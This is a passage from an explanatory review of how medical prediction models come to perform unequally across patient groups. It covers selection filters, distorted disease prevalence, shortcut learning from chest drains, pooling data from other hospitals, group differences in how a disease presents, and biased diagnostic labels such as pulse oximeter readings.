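Researchers themselves also select patients, usually by requiring complete data. The Alzheimer's study counted people as having stable impairment only if they had a valid diagnosis three to five years after the scan, which excluded from that group anyone who died or dropped out earlier without developing Alzheimer's. Chauhan and colleagues simulated selection on COVID-19 data that already excluded every record with a missing value.

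Requiring certain measurements can exclude most patients from a dataset. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, started with 49,694 children from the Philadelphia area who had become obese, each matched to a child of healthy weight. They kept only the pairs in which both children had a recorded body mass index at two successive visits, which removed 90% of the pairs and left 4,843. Much of the loss came from the matching. Of the obese children, 15,522 had the necessary measurements, but more than 10,000 of those were excluded because their match did not.

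The resulting models, of four kinds, had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.80 across demographic groups. They did better for Black children (25% of the final sample) and for children on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes (32%). One might have expected them to do worse for children from poorer families because, as Xu and colleagues note, patients with less access to care have less information in their records. Campbell and colleagues think the models did better for these groups because the diagnoses most predictive of obesity were more common in them.

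This result is a counterexample to the idea that a model always does worse for a minority. It is weaker evidence that the exclusions did no harm, because the test patients had passed the same filter as the training patients. The AUROC therefore describes only children with regular visits and measurements, and children on Medicaid who rarely see a doctor may be quite different from those who go regularly.

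Such filters are common, and papers often describe them poorly. Chauhan and colleagues cite a review of reviews that covered 2,104 medical prediction models. Of the 1,039 models that were assessed separately for each source of bias, a quarter had a high risk of bias from how researchers chose participants.

### A distorted share of ill patients

Suppose a disease affects 10% of women and 10% of men, but ill women tend to go to a different hospital, so only 2% of the women in the dataset have it. Suppose also that a certain sign on a scan is nine times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. The odds that a man in the dataset is ill are 10:90. The sign multiplies these odds by nine, to 90:90, so a man with the sign has a 50% chance of being ill. For women, the same calculation gives odds of 18:98, or a chance of about 16%, although the true figure is also 50%. A clinic that used these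 estimates to follow up everyone above 30% would therefore call back men with this sign but not women.

The error can occur as long as the model can tell women from men, which is easy on many kinds of scan. Balancing the sexes or adding patients from the same hospital won't correct it. The error doesn't change the AUROC among women, because it shrinks all their predicted odds by the same factor. If the test set comes from the same hospital, the low probabilities will also look correct.

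*Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* tested this effect on photoacoustic tomography, which forms images from the sound that tissue gives off when it absorbs light. The training sets ranged from one in which an arterial disease was equally common in both sexes to one in which every patient with the disease was a man. The models learned a shortcut that made them biased by sex. The test pool had only 40 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

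Reweighting suits this problem better than it suits a shortage of patients. In the example, counting each ill woman about 5.4 times would restore the correct 10%. However, the developer must get the true prevalence from outside the dataset. A popular version, which Xu and colleagues describe, weights each combination of group and outcome so that group and outcome become independent. This assumes that the disease is equally common in every group. If it is more common in one, the weights remove correct information.

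### Did more African faces fix Face2Gene?

The Face2Gene figures for Down syndrome, 80% for Caucasian patients and 36.8% for African patients, come from *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient*, by Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues, who tested the program in 2015. Face2Gene returns a ranked list of possible syndromes. Among patients who had Down syndrome, it appeared in the first ten for 16 of 20 Flemish patients and 7 of 19 African patients, so the percentages are not accuracies in the ordinary sense.

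The team suspected that the program had trained mostly on Caucasian faces, so they gave it photographs of 55 African patients with Down syndrome and 55 without it. The results for new patients changed as follows.

| Patients with Down syndrome among the first ten matches | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African, with Down syndrome | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| African, without Down syndrome | 0 of 54 | 46 of 54 |
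| Flemish, with Down syndrome | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Training on the added faces closed the gap in sensitivity but caused many false positives. By the top-ten criterion, the program classified 61 of the 73 African patients correctly before the extra training and only 26 afterwards. The ranking was still somewhat informative, since Down syndrome tended to rank higher for patients who had it. But a doctor who treated the first ten matches as worth checking would have suspected Down syndrome in nearly every African patient with an intellectual disability.

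Lumaka and colleagues blame the choice of new images. The program had been trained on few African faces with other syndromes or with none, so the new images led it to associate African faces with Down syndrome. Adding them fixed the shortage of African patients but distorted the share of those patients who had Down syndrome. The researchers expected the problem to shrink as users uploaded African cases with a wider range of diagnoses.

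Later versions seem to recognise more syndromes across ethnic groups. *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, a study of the algorithm behind Face2Gene, mentions newer evaluations in which ethnicity had no major influence on sensitivity. In Colombia, *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases* found that the program ranked Down syndrome first for every patient who had it, although its similarity scores varied more than they did for Europeans. Both findings concern patients who have a syndrome, whereas the fault that appeared in 2015 affected patients without one. A test of sensitivity alone would have missed that fault and made the retraining look completely successful.

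### Does adding data from other hospitals help?

Once a hospital has used all its own records to train a model, it can usually get more data only from elsewhere. Adding outside patients reduces variance, but they may differ from the hospital's own patients in age, treatment or death rate, and training on them may make the model fit the hospital's own patients less well. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this trade-off by predicting deaths at 12 of the larger hospitals in eICU, a database of intensive-care patients from 208 US hospitals. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

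Shen and colleagues found that the similarity between hospitals predicted fairly well how adding data from other hospitals would change a model's overall performance, but it did not predict the effect on groups. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. When data from the three most similar hospitals were added, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups fell from 0.329 to 0.050 at hospital 443 but rose from 0.198 to 0.448 at hospital 199. The researchers attributed the rise to small samples. Hospital 199 had only 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a random test set of 400 would include about seven.

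Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, followed this up with the same 12 hospitals and with MIMIC-IV, a database from a hospital in Boston, where they treated elective, urgent and emergency admissions as separate sources. For each eICU hospital they trained a model on 1,000 patients, added up to 1,000 from another source and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group. They then checked three ways of choosing the source:

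- the source that most increases the group's share of the training data;
- the source with the most patients from the group;
- the source whose patients from the group most resemble those at the target hospital.

None of these three strategies reliably predicted whether the group would benefit. At hospital 458, every added source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost all of them reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Sometimes even adding data from the same hospital made a group's results worse. The only exception was a type of neural network for time series. With it, all three strategies predicted gains for Black patients, but not for other groups.

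Part of this inconsistency is probably noise. In the Boston data, adding emergency patients to the urgent ones raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 for Black patients. But the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients, so a single patient accounts for about six points. With groups this small, a strategy could help moderately without producing a significant correlation. The study is good evidence that a hospital can't rely on these rules, but weaker evidence that a group's share has no effect.

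Tan and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call mean discrepancy: the difference between the share of a group's patients whom the model expects to die and the share who do. If 10 of 100 patients die and the model predicts four deaths, it must be wrong about at least six patients, so its accuracy can't exceed 94%. With $FN$ for missed deaths, $FP$ for false alarms and $n$ for the number of patients,

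$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP}{n} \le 1 - \frac{|FN - FP|}{n}$$

and the last fraction is the mean discrepancy. Added data that pushed the predicted death rate away from a group's true rate tended to lower accuracy for that group, significantly so for the minority groups. This fits the account of distorted shares, because death rates differ a lot between hospitals: about 2% at hospital 73, compared with 5% to 10% at others.

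The correlation partly results from how the two measures are defined, though. If a model predicts hardly any deaths, nearly all its errors are missed deaths, so the discrepancy and the error rate are almost equal. The rule that follows from the correlation, to choose the source that reduces the discrepancy most, is also inconvenient to apply because a hospital must first obtain each candidate dataset and train a model on it.

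The team also tried calibration, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities so that, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk of death die. They fitted the adjustment on 200 patients held out from training. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most helpful, the median and the least helpful added source.

| Added source | Black, uncalibrated | Black, calibrated | Other, uncalibrated | Other, calibrated | White, uncalibrated | White, calibrated |
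|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that combining data selection with calibration generally works best and also improves the worst case. Their results fully support this only for White patients. With the best source, calibration helped patients recorded as "Other" but slightly reduced the gain for Black patients. With the worst source, it made results worse for both groups. A likely reason is that most of the 200 patients used for calibration were White, so the adjustment suited them. If so, the original shortage of patients from other groups recurred during calibration.

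The gains in the top row are also optimistic because they come from picking the best of about a dozen sources after seeing the results. The best of a dozen noisy results will look good even if no source helps. A hospital choosing a source in advance should expect a gain closer to the median, which for Black patients was 0.6 points without calibration and 1.5 points with it.

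## What happens when a disease looks different from one group to another?

A model often does worse in a group where a disease looks different, and the right remedy depends on the kind of difference. "Complexity bias" can refer to any of three kinds. The disease may take more forms in one group, so the model needs more examples. The same sign may point to disease in one group but not in another, so a single rule fits both badly. Or the inputs may contain less information about the disease in one group, in which case adding more patients won't close the gap.

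### What each kind of complexity predicts

Suppose pneumonia produces two patterns on X-rays in group A and eight in group B. With 400 ill patients from each group, the model trains on about 200 examples of each pattern in A but only 50 in B. The developer can reduce the model's error in B by collecting data from more patients in that group.

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain sign have the disease in group A, but only 10% do in group B. If the sign is equally common in both groups and 90% of patients come from A, a model that can't tell the groups apart will learn a probability of 55%. It will raise false alarms for nine out of ten patients with the sign in B. Petersen and colleagues call this concept shift and see only two solutions. The developer can make separate predictions for each group, which means training on fewer patients each time, or add inputs that explain why the sign's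 meaning differs.

If the inputs are less informative in group B, the developer needs a new measurement. Petersen and colleagues also suggest changing the prediction task or the population the model serves.

These explanations predict different results when a developer experiments with the training data:

| What differs in group B | Model trained only on B, with as many patients as A | Many more patients from B | Model told each patient's group | Remedy |
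|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied presentation | Still worse than A | Gap closes | Little change | Collect data from B |
| Signs have another meaning | About as good as A | Gap stays if the model can't tell the groups apart | Gap closes | Use group information |
| Inputs less informative | Still worse than A | Gap stays | Little change | Measure something new |

The first and last rows look the same until someone collects much more data. The fourth column is less useful for images that already reveal the group, since adding a patient's sex as an input doesn't help if the model can already detect it from the X-ray.

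### Clinical reasons for a difference

Some differences come from the body. Breast tissue lies in front of the lungs on a chest X-ray, and Petersen and colleagues cite evidence that abdominal ultrasound and electrical recordings from muscles are of lower quality in obese patients. They also suggest that unmeasured hormones make some predictions harder in women, which is plausible, but they cite an article on schizophrenia trials rather than a test of a prediction model.

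Age has clearer effects. *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning* (Kaur, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict heart failure within five years. Its AUROC was 0.80 in patients aged up to 40 and 0.66 in those over 80. A review, *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, reports a similar fall for a model that detects faulty heart valves, from 0.81 in patients aged 18–60 to 0.73 in those aged 81 and over.

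The training data leaned towards older patients, and 35.6% of those over 80 developed heart failure, compared with 8.7% of the youngest group. A shortage of older patients therefore can't explain the result for heart failure. Training a separate model for each age group didn't help, which suggests that ECGs are less informative in old age. Kaur and colleagues think that the ECGs of healthy and ill people differ more obviously among the young. This could be because older people more often have other illnesses, but the study did not test this.

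Patients from different groups may also reach the doctor at different stages of disease. The review *Fairness or Fallacy?* (2026) attributes delayed melanoma diagnoses in dark-skinned patients to implicit bias, among other causes of unequal care. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) point out in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that delay can make a model look better for the group that experiences it, because advanced disease is often easier to see.

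Suppose a model finds 90% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones in group A, but only 85% and 50% in group B. If half of the ill patients in A have advanced disease, the model finds 75% of them overall. If 80% of the ill patients in B have advanced disease, it finds 78%. The model is worse for group B at both stages, yet its overall detection rate is higher for B. Ferrante and Echeveste therefore recommend recording more than "disease" or "no disease" wherever possible.

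Scanning equipment can also affect how well a model performs. *The Protocol Genome A Self Supervised Learning Framework from DICOM Headers* (2025) reports an AUROC gap of 0.062 on a CT task between the scanner manufacturers with the highest and lowest scores. The gap fell to 0.024 with a model that also learned from the scanner settings stored in each image file. If one patient group's hospitals mostly use one manufacturer's scanners, the difference will show up as a gap between patient groups. The study's manufacturers also correspond to different hospitals, so some of the gap may come from differences between patients rather than scanners.

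### Does breast tissue explain the sex gap on chest X-rays?

Larrazabal and colleagues found that their models were worse at detecting pneumothorax in women even when trained only on women. Breast tissue was a plausible explanation. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using the same US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and CheXpert.

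They used one X-ray per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred and could have dominated the training. If a patient had several, they preferred one labelled with the disease, since "no finding" labels are often wrong. They then trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women and made three comparisons:

- They cropped the lower two fifths of every image to leave only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained.
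- They compared the two datasets. For pneumothorax, the models did better in men in the NIH data, whatever the share of women in training. In CheXpert they did better in women.
- They tested models from each dataset on the other. Large gaps appeared only on NIH test images, regardless of where the model had trained.

The reversal between datasets is stronger evidence than the cropping, since anatomy should have much the same effect in both datasets. It makes breast tissue very unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Anatomy could still have a small effect that is hidden by a larger one from the dataset. Weng and colleagues also could not rule out label errors, differences in image quality or other differences between the men and women in the data.

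A year later, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, identified chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat pneumothorax, as a likely cause. They grouped X-rays that the model represented similarly and compared the groups with the best and worst predictions. The model gave higher scores for pneumothorax when the patient had a drain, in both datasets and both sexes, whether or not the patient had the disease.

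Drains weren't equally common in men and women:

| Share of patients with a chest drain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH data, the drains would help the model detect disease in ill men more often than in ill women. In CheXpert, they would mostly cause false alarms in men. This fits the reversal that Weng and colleagues found.

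Olesen and colleagues then compared the sexes in CheXpert on two test sets. The gap in AUROC was significant on the set that kept the natural distribution of drains, but not on the set that had equal shares of men and women with drains. They conclude that drains explain most of the gap. The evidence is good for CheXpert but weaker for the NIH data, where the gap was larger. Nobody had annotated drains in NIH patients without pneumothorax, so the team could not run the same test there. X-rays with good and bad predictions also differed in the patients' other illnesses, which the team did not investigate further. CheXpert had only 972 annotated X-rays, so a small gap could easily have gone undetected.

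If drains are the main cause, this well-known example of a disease that is "harder" to detect in women isn't complexity bias. More X-rays of women from the same hospitals would contain the same shortcut. The shortcut is also a problem for men, because a drain means doctors have already found the pneumothorax. The model does worst on untreated patients, who have the most to gain from a diagnosis.

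### Signs of depression on Facebook

A study of depression gives better evidence of a real difference between groups in how informative the inputs are. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 English speakers in the United States for *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*. Half were Black and half were White, and the two groups had similar ages and a similar share of women. The participants shared their Facebook posts and filled in the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

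Psychologists have long known that people with depression tend to say "I", "me" and "my" more often. In this study, the link held for White participants but not for Black participants. Black participants used these words more overall, and their usage varied about as much from person to person as White participants' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why the link was absent. Of 23 negative topics associated with depression in the whole sample, five, including self-criticism and despair, were associated with it only in White participants.

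Rai and colleagues then trained models on each group separately and tested each model on both groups. The table gives the correlation between predicted and reported depression. The first model used word counts and topics, and the second used BERT, a neural network that turns text into numbers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Word counts and topics | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | White participants | 0.392 | 0.347 |
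| White participants | Black participants | 0.132 | 0.104 |
| Black participants | Black participants | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| Black participants | White participants | 0.204 | 0.161 |

The equal group sizes rule out the simplest explanation, that the model had seen too few Black participants compared with White ones. The third row also counts against a mere difference in vocabulary. If Black participants had expressed depression just as clearly but in other words, a model trained on their posts should have worked for them. (The fact that this model did better on White participants is less remarkable than it looks. With 434 people in each group, the difference between 0.126 and 0.204 could be chance.)

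Two explanations from the first table remain. The posts may contain less information about depression in Black participants, or the signs may vary so much that 434 people are too few to learn them from. Training on a much larger sample would help to decide between them. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features they did not examine, such as tone and speed of speech.

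De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objects that the result may be specific to Facebook. Posts there are public, and people who face prejudice have more reason to show signs of mental illness only in private. If that is right, the remedy is a different source of text, and collecting more Facebook posts would waste money.

Differences in income or education might also explain the result. Rai and colleagues say that matching the groups ruled out other variables, but they describe matching only on age and gender. Or the questionnaire might measure depression less accurately in one group, which would lower the correlations there even if the posts were equally informative.

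The pronoun marker is also unreliable in other settings. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" words and depression severity in Korean speakers with bipolar disorder. One suggested explanation is that Korean speakers often leave out the pronoun, so the measure loses its value for a reason unrelated to the illness.

### Heart failure in young Black women

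Kaur and colleagues' heart-failure model performed about equally well in every racial group overall, with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.79. Among patients aged up to 40, however, its AUROC was 0.69 in Black patients and between 0.80 and 0.82 in White, Hispanic and Asian patients, a difference that came mostly from women.

Cardiologists have described harmless ECG patterns in healthy Black women that would suggest disease in a White patient, such as a flattened ST segment (the stretch between two waves in a heartbeat). Only 4% of the patients in the study were Black, so the model may have learned what these patterns mean mainly from White patients. If so, giving the model each patient's race or training a separate model for Black patients should help.

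Kaur and colleagues tried both, as well as a dataset with equal numbers from four racial and ethnic groups. None of these changes removed the gap. Adding race, sex and age to the inputs did not significantly improve results for any group defined by race and age. It did narrow the racial gap among young patients, but partly because the other groups' results got worse.

The experiments don't show that ECGs contain less information about future heart failure in young Black women, because two of the three also reduced the amount of training data. To balance the dataset, the researchers had to limit each group to the number of Black patients, and the separate model for Black patients was trained on a small fraction of the data. Adding race to the inputs is a better test because it keeps every patient. But it could fail to help because the data include too few young Black women with heart failure,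 or because the model can already infer race from the ECG. The 95% confidence interval for young Black patients is wide (0.64 to 0.75), which suggests that there were few cases.

The labels might also contribute. Doctors may miss heart failure more often in Black patients and in women, and the study excluded people without five years of follow-up at Stanford. Kaur and colleagues argue that missed diagnoses would only strengthen their finding that the model underestimates risk in Black patients. This argument is reasonable for the predicted probabilities but not for the AUROC, because high scores for women with unrecorded heart failure count as mistakes and could create part of the gap.

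Lowering the cut-off for calling young Black women high-risk from a predicted probability of 20% to 15% did help, catching about 21 percentage points more of those who developed heart failure. This is useful in a clinic, but it leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.69.

### Hard cases that cut across race, sex and age

Recent work suggests that race, sex and age are often poor guides to which patients a model performs badly on. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) used an algorithm to sort chest X-rays into groups. A model was about 90% accurate in most of the groups but less than 60% accurate in a few. The groups matched visible features of the images but did not correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity. Sorting patients by the recorded characteristics did not reveal any group with such low accuracy.

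*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found something similar for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Across the discovered groups, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 and the true positive rate from 10% to 98%. In one group, the model called nearly everyone ill, catching 98% of the ill patients but correctly clearing fewer than 2% of the healthy ones. The true positive rate differed significantly in 6 of 17 groups, while about one would be expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

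A gap between men and women can therefore arise because a difficult kind of image is more common in one sex, as with the chest drains. It can also arise at the decision threshold that all groups share, according to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). The paper cites work by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view. Neither case requires the disease to look different in the two groups.

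### Training can widen a difference in difficulty

Even when one group really is harder, the gap may be larger than it has to be. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, measured this by training one model on each group separately and another on both together. They define an amplification factor

$$k = \frac{d}{\tilde{d}}$$

where $\tilde{d}$ is the accuracy gap between the separately trained models and $d$ is the gap for the model trained on both groups. If the separate models are 90% and 80% accurate, a $k$ of 1.2 means that joint training widens the gap from 10 points to 12.

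The main experiments used everyday photographs, which made it possible to control how difficult each group was. In one task, the model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the hard group. The groups were the same size and had the same share of each answer, so neither a shortage of data nor a difference in prevalence could cause a gap between them.

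Across 30 such tasks, the widely used network ResNet-18 had a $k$ of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, an older, much simpler network, had a $k$ of 0.84 ± 0.04 but poor overall accuracy. Bell and Sagun attribute the amplification to neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first. The factor peaked early in training, so developers who stop training early, as many do to avoid memorisation, may be left with a wider gap. Making ResNet-18 wider reduced $k$ almost to 1.

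The same effect appeared when a model guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces. The model did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black, even though every racial group had the same number of images and the same mix of ages. The gap between this group and all but one of the others was larger than expected from training on each group separately. The gap narrowed when more Black faces were added, making that group about 1.6 times the size of each other group. Giving the existing Black faces double weight also helped, but less.

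These results support collecting extra data from the group that does worst, even if it already makes up its full share of the dataset. However, none of the experiments used medical data, and a factor of 1.19 is modest because it means about 84% of the gap was already there when each group had its own model.

Bell and Sagun also show that difficulty depends on the model. When they ranked pairs of image categories from easiest to hardest, the order differed between models. A gap that persists in one model is therefore weak evidence that the inputs lack information, because another model might use information that the first did not.

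### Levelling down

A developer can always close a performance gap between two groups by making predictions worse for the group that does better. Ferrante and Echeveste describe the crudest way to do this, replacing some of the predictions with coin tosses. As the share of coin tosses grows, performance for both groups approaches chance, so the gap closes but the model becomes useless.

More sophisticated methods can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Many add a penalty to the loss function when results differ between groups. If the model does worse on group B because that group's X-rays are blurred, it may be able to reduce the penalty only by making more mistakes on group A.

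Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, tested whether ten methods for reducing bias did better than ordinary training on ten medical imaging datasets. They trained more than 7,000 models, and no method did significantly better. They also cite earlier work on image models in which such methods usually equalized performance by lowering it for the better-served group, and often lowered it for both. Differences in difficulty between groups could explain these failures, as Petersen and colleagues argue, but the datasets also had label errors and other faults that the methods may not have been able to correct.

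The choice of model depends a lot on what the developer is trying to achieve. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Model | AUROC in group A | AUROC in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

A developer who wants the smallest gap will choose model 2, which is the worst for both groups. Zong and colleagues prefer max-min fairness for diagnosis, which means choosing the model whose worst-off group does best, in this case model 3. They think equality matters more when patients compete for something scarce, such as intensive-care beds, because giving it to one patient means another goes without.

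Max-min fairness can also give strange results. It would rank a model with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.821 above model 3, even though group A would lose a lot and group B would gain almost nothing. Ferrante and Echeveste advise reporting the results for every group alongside the average and the gap, which at least makes such a trade-off visible.

Improving results for the worse-served group usually takes better data. Petersen and colleagues cite Daneshjou and colleagues, who greatly reduced a skin disease model's performance gap between skin colours by training it further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The new data provided both more examples and more reliable labels, so we can't tell from this result which mattered more.

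### When should a model use a biological difference?

If a sign means different things in men and women, a model that doesn't account for sex will be less accurate. Some fairness methods make this problem worse by deliberately removing information about sex or race from a model's internal representation. *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (2026) warns that removing this information can harm patients who are already underserved, and notes that doctors routinely consider a patient's characteristics when they read a scan.

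Some differences in presentation come from local policy rather than biology. Jones and colleagues give an example of each. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because of natural differences in breast density, and a model should use this. In their other example, patients in different places have ultrasound scans at different stages of disease because local referral policies differ. A model trained on these scans may learn to recognise each location from marks left by its scanner and adjust its diagnosis accordingly. It would then fail if the referral policies changed.

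The two cases can produce identical patterns in the data, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining a setting without bias and asking whether the difference would still exist. If it would, ordinary training is suitable, and the developer might also give the model the patient's group as an input. If it would not, they think collecting better data may be the only reliable solution.

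This question is helpful, but answering it doesn't settle what a hospital should do now. Late referral is unfair, but next year's patients will probably also arrive late, and a model designed as if they arrived on time could serve them worse. In their framework, Jones and colleagues do consider whether the difference will persist where the model is used, along with whether it has a known biological mechanism and whether a medical ethicist would accept using the information.

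Measuring the cause of the difference is often better than relying on the group. Breast density varies among women, and not every Black woman has an unusual ECG, so a model given only a patient's sex or race will still be wrong about many individuals. Recording breast density, or comparing a new ECG with an earlier one from the same patient, would give the model more specific information. Recording the stage of disease would also help with the ultrasound scans, although it would not get patients referred sooner.

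## What happens when diagnoses are recorded less accurately in one group?

A model trained on diagnoses that are less accurate in one group will often repeat the errors in that group. Testing the model against the same records won't reveal these errors, and adding more data from the same source won't correct them. Remedies that can work either replace the recorded diagnosis with a different label or account for how the diagnosis was produced.

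### A formal definition

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a systematic mismatch between the observed label and the outcome that the developer wants to predict, where the pattern of the mismatch differs between groups. In the notation used so far, the label $Y$ is biased with respect to the true outcome $T$ if, for some group $g$,

$$P(Y = T \mid G = g) \neq P(Y = T \mid G \neq g)$$

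where $G$ is the patient's group. If the records are right for every patient in group A but miss 50 ill patients among 1,000 in group B, the two probabilities are 100% and 95%.

The formula is cruder than the verbal definition. Suppose doctors wrongly diagnose a disease in 5% of patients in group A and overlook it in 5% of patients in group B. The labels are right for 95% of each group, so the formula detects no bias, but a model trained on them would overestimate the risk in A and underestimate it in B. The formula can also detect bias where doctors are equally good at spotting the disease. If they miss a quarter of ill patients in both groups, and 20% of A but 40% of B are ill, the labels are right for 95% of A and 90% of B. It is safer to compare two error rates between the groups, the share of ill patients labelled healthy and the share of healthy patients labelled ill.

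Label bias also differs from random label noise, which does less harm. Many methods for learning from noisy labels assume that errors are random, and Li and colleagues point out that this assumption excludes biases that a whole profession or society may share.

Nobody can establish label bias from the dataset alone, because the true outcome isn't in it. Suppose 20% of group A and 15% of group B have a recorded diagnosis. B may be healthier, or a quarter of its cases may be unrecorded, and the dataset could be the same either way. Whether a label is biased also depends on the task. Hospital bills are a good label for a model that forecasts spending but a biased one for a model meant to identify sick patients. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, say that developers can generally find other faults by checking a model's performance in each group, but that finding label bias requires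 outside knowledge of how the outcomes were recorded.

### How errors enter the records

Many diagnostic labels begin as one clinician's judgement. According to *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024), error rates can vary with a patient's social position, partly because of clinicians' implicit biases and partly because patients with public insurance or none receive worse care than those with private insurance. Hospital admission is a poor substitute for a diagnosis, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026), because people who can't afford care or have few services nearby will look healthier in the data than they are.

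A correct diagnosis can also be recorded wrongly. Developers often use software to extract labels from written reports, and Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that does this less accurately for reports in some languages. This is probably the easiest kind of label bias to repair, because someone can reread the report to find the right answer. Software also produced the labels in the large public chest X-ray collections, which is one reason researchers disagree about what models trained on them get wrong.

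Sometimes the misleading labels are in the better-served group. Paulus and Kent note that recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer are inflated in affluent communities, where people get more screening. Suppose that in both a rich and a poor district, 10 in 1,000 people have a thyroid cancer that will make them ill. Scans in the rich district also find 10 harmless cancers per 1,000 people. A model trained on diagnoses will estimate twice the risk for the rich district. If a health service then uses the model to decide whom to screen, the rich district will get even more scans, which will find more harmless cancers.

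Paulus and Kent describe a similar loop in intensive care. If the hospitals that usually treat certain patients give less aggressive or lower-quality care, a model may predict that those patients will die. Doctors who trust the prediction might then withdraw treatment earlier, and the resulting deaths would seem to confirm it. The true outcome is whether a patient would die under ideal care, which no hospital can record.

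### Pulse oximeters

A measuring device can produce biased labels without any human misjudgement. Pulse oximeters, which miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients, are the standard example. Li and colleagues describe efforts to build models that adjust a patient's ventilator automatically. If such a model learns to predict oximeter readings, it may adjust the ventilator wrongly or too late for Black patients. Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 87% but the oximeter shows 93%. A model that predicts 93% will look perfectly accurate in a test against oximeter readings. (When the reading is an input and not the label, Paulus and Kent call the problem feature bias.)

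*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip devices that patients in England had used at home during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers compared 11,018 readings from 903 critically ill adults with measurements from arterial blood. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which is more precise than inferring it from recorded race. All five devices overestimated oxygen levels when they were low, which is when an overestimate is most dangerous.

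The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, on how manufacturers should test new devices, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation. The FDA also recommended that manufacturers check devices it had already cleared, and planned to publish an online list of devices labelled as performing equally well across skin tones.

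The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists its completion among the agency's second-tier priorities for fiscal year 2027. The recommendations are non-binding. Better devices wouldn't correct the readings already in hospital records, so developers who train on older data will have to deal with the error for years.

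### Patients who never had the test

Many datasets count patients without a test result as healthy. Some definitions of sepsis, for example, require a blood culture, so a patient who never had one is negative by definition. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied the effect on prediction models. Let $t$ be 1 for patients who had the test and 0 for the rest. If the test is perfectly accurate, then

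$$Y = T \times t$$

and the only wrong labels belong to ill patients who went untested.

They use "disparate censorship" to mean that doctors test two groups at different overall rates, and "undertesting" to mean that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. A healthier group may have fewer tests without being undertested, and a sicker group can be undertested even when the overall rates are equal.

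Undertesting doesn't always create a performance gap. If the inputs have the same distribution and the same relationship to the disease in both groups, the model can't treat the groups differently, though it may still underestimate everyone's risk.

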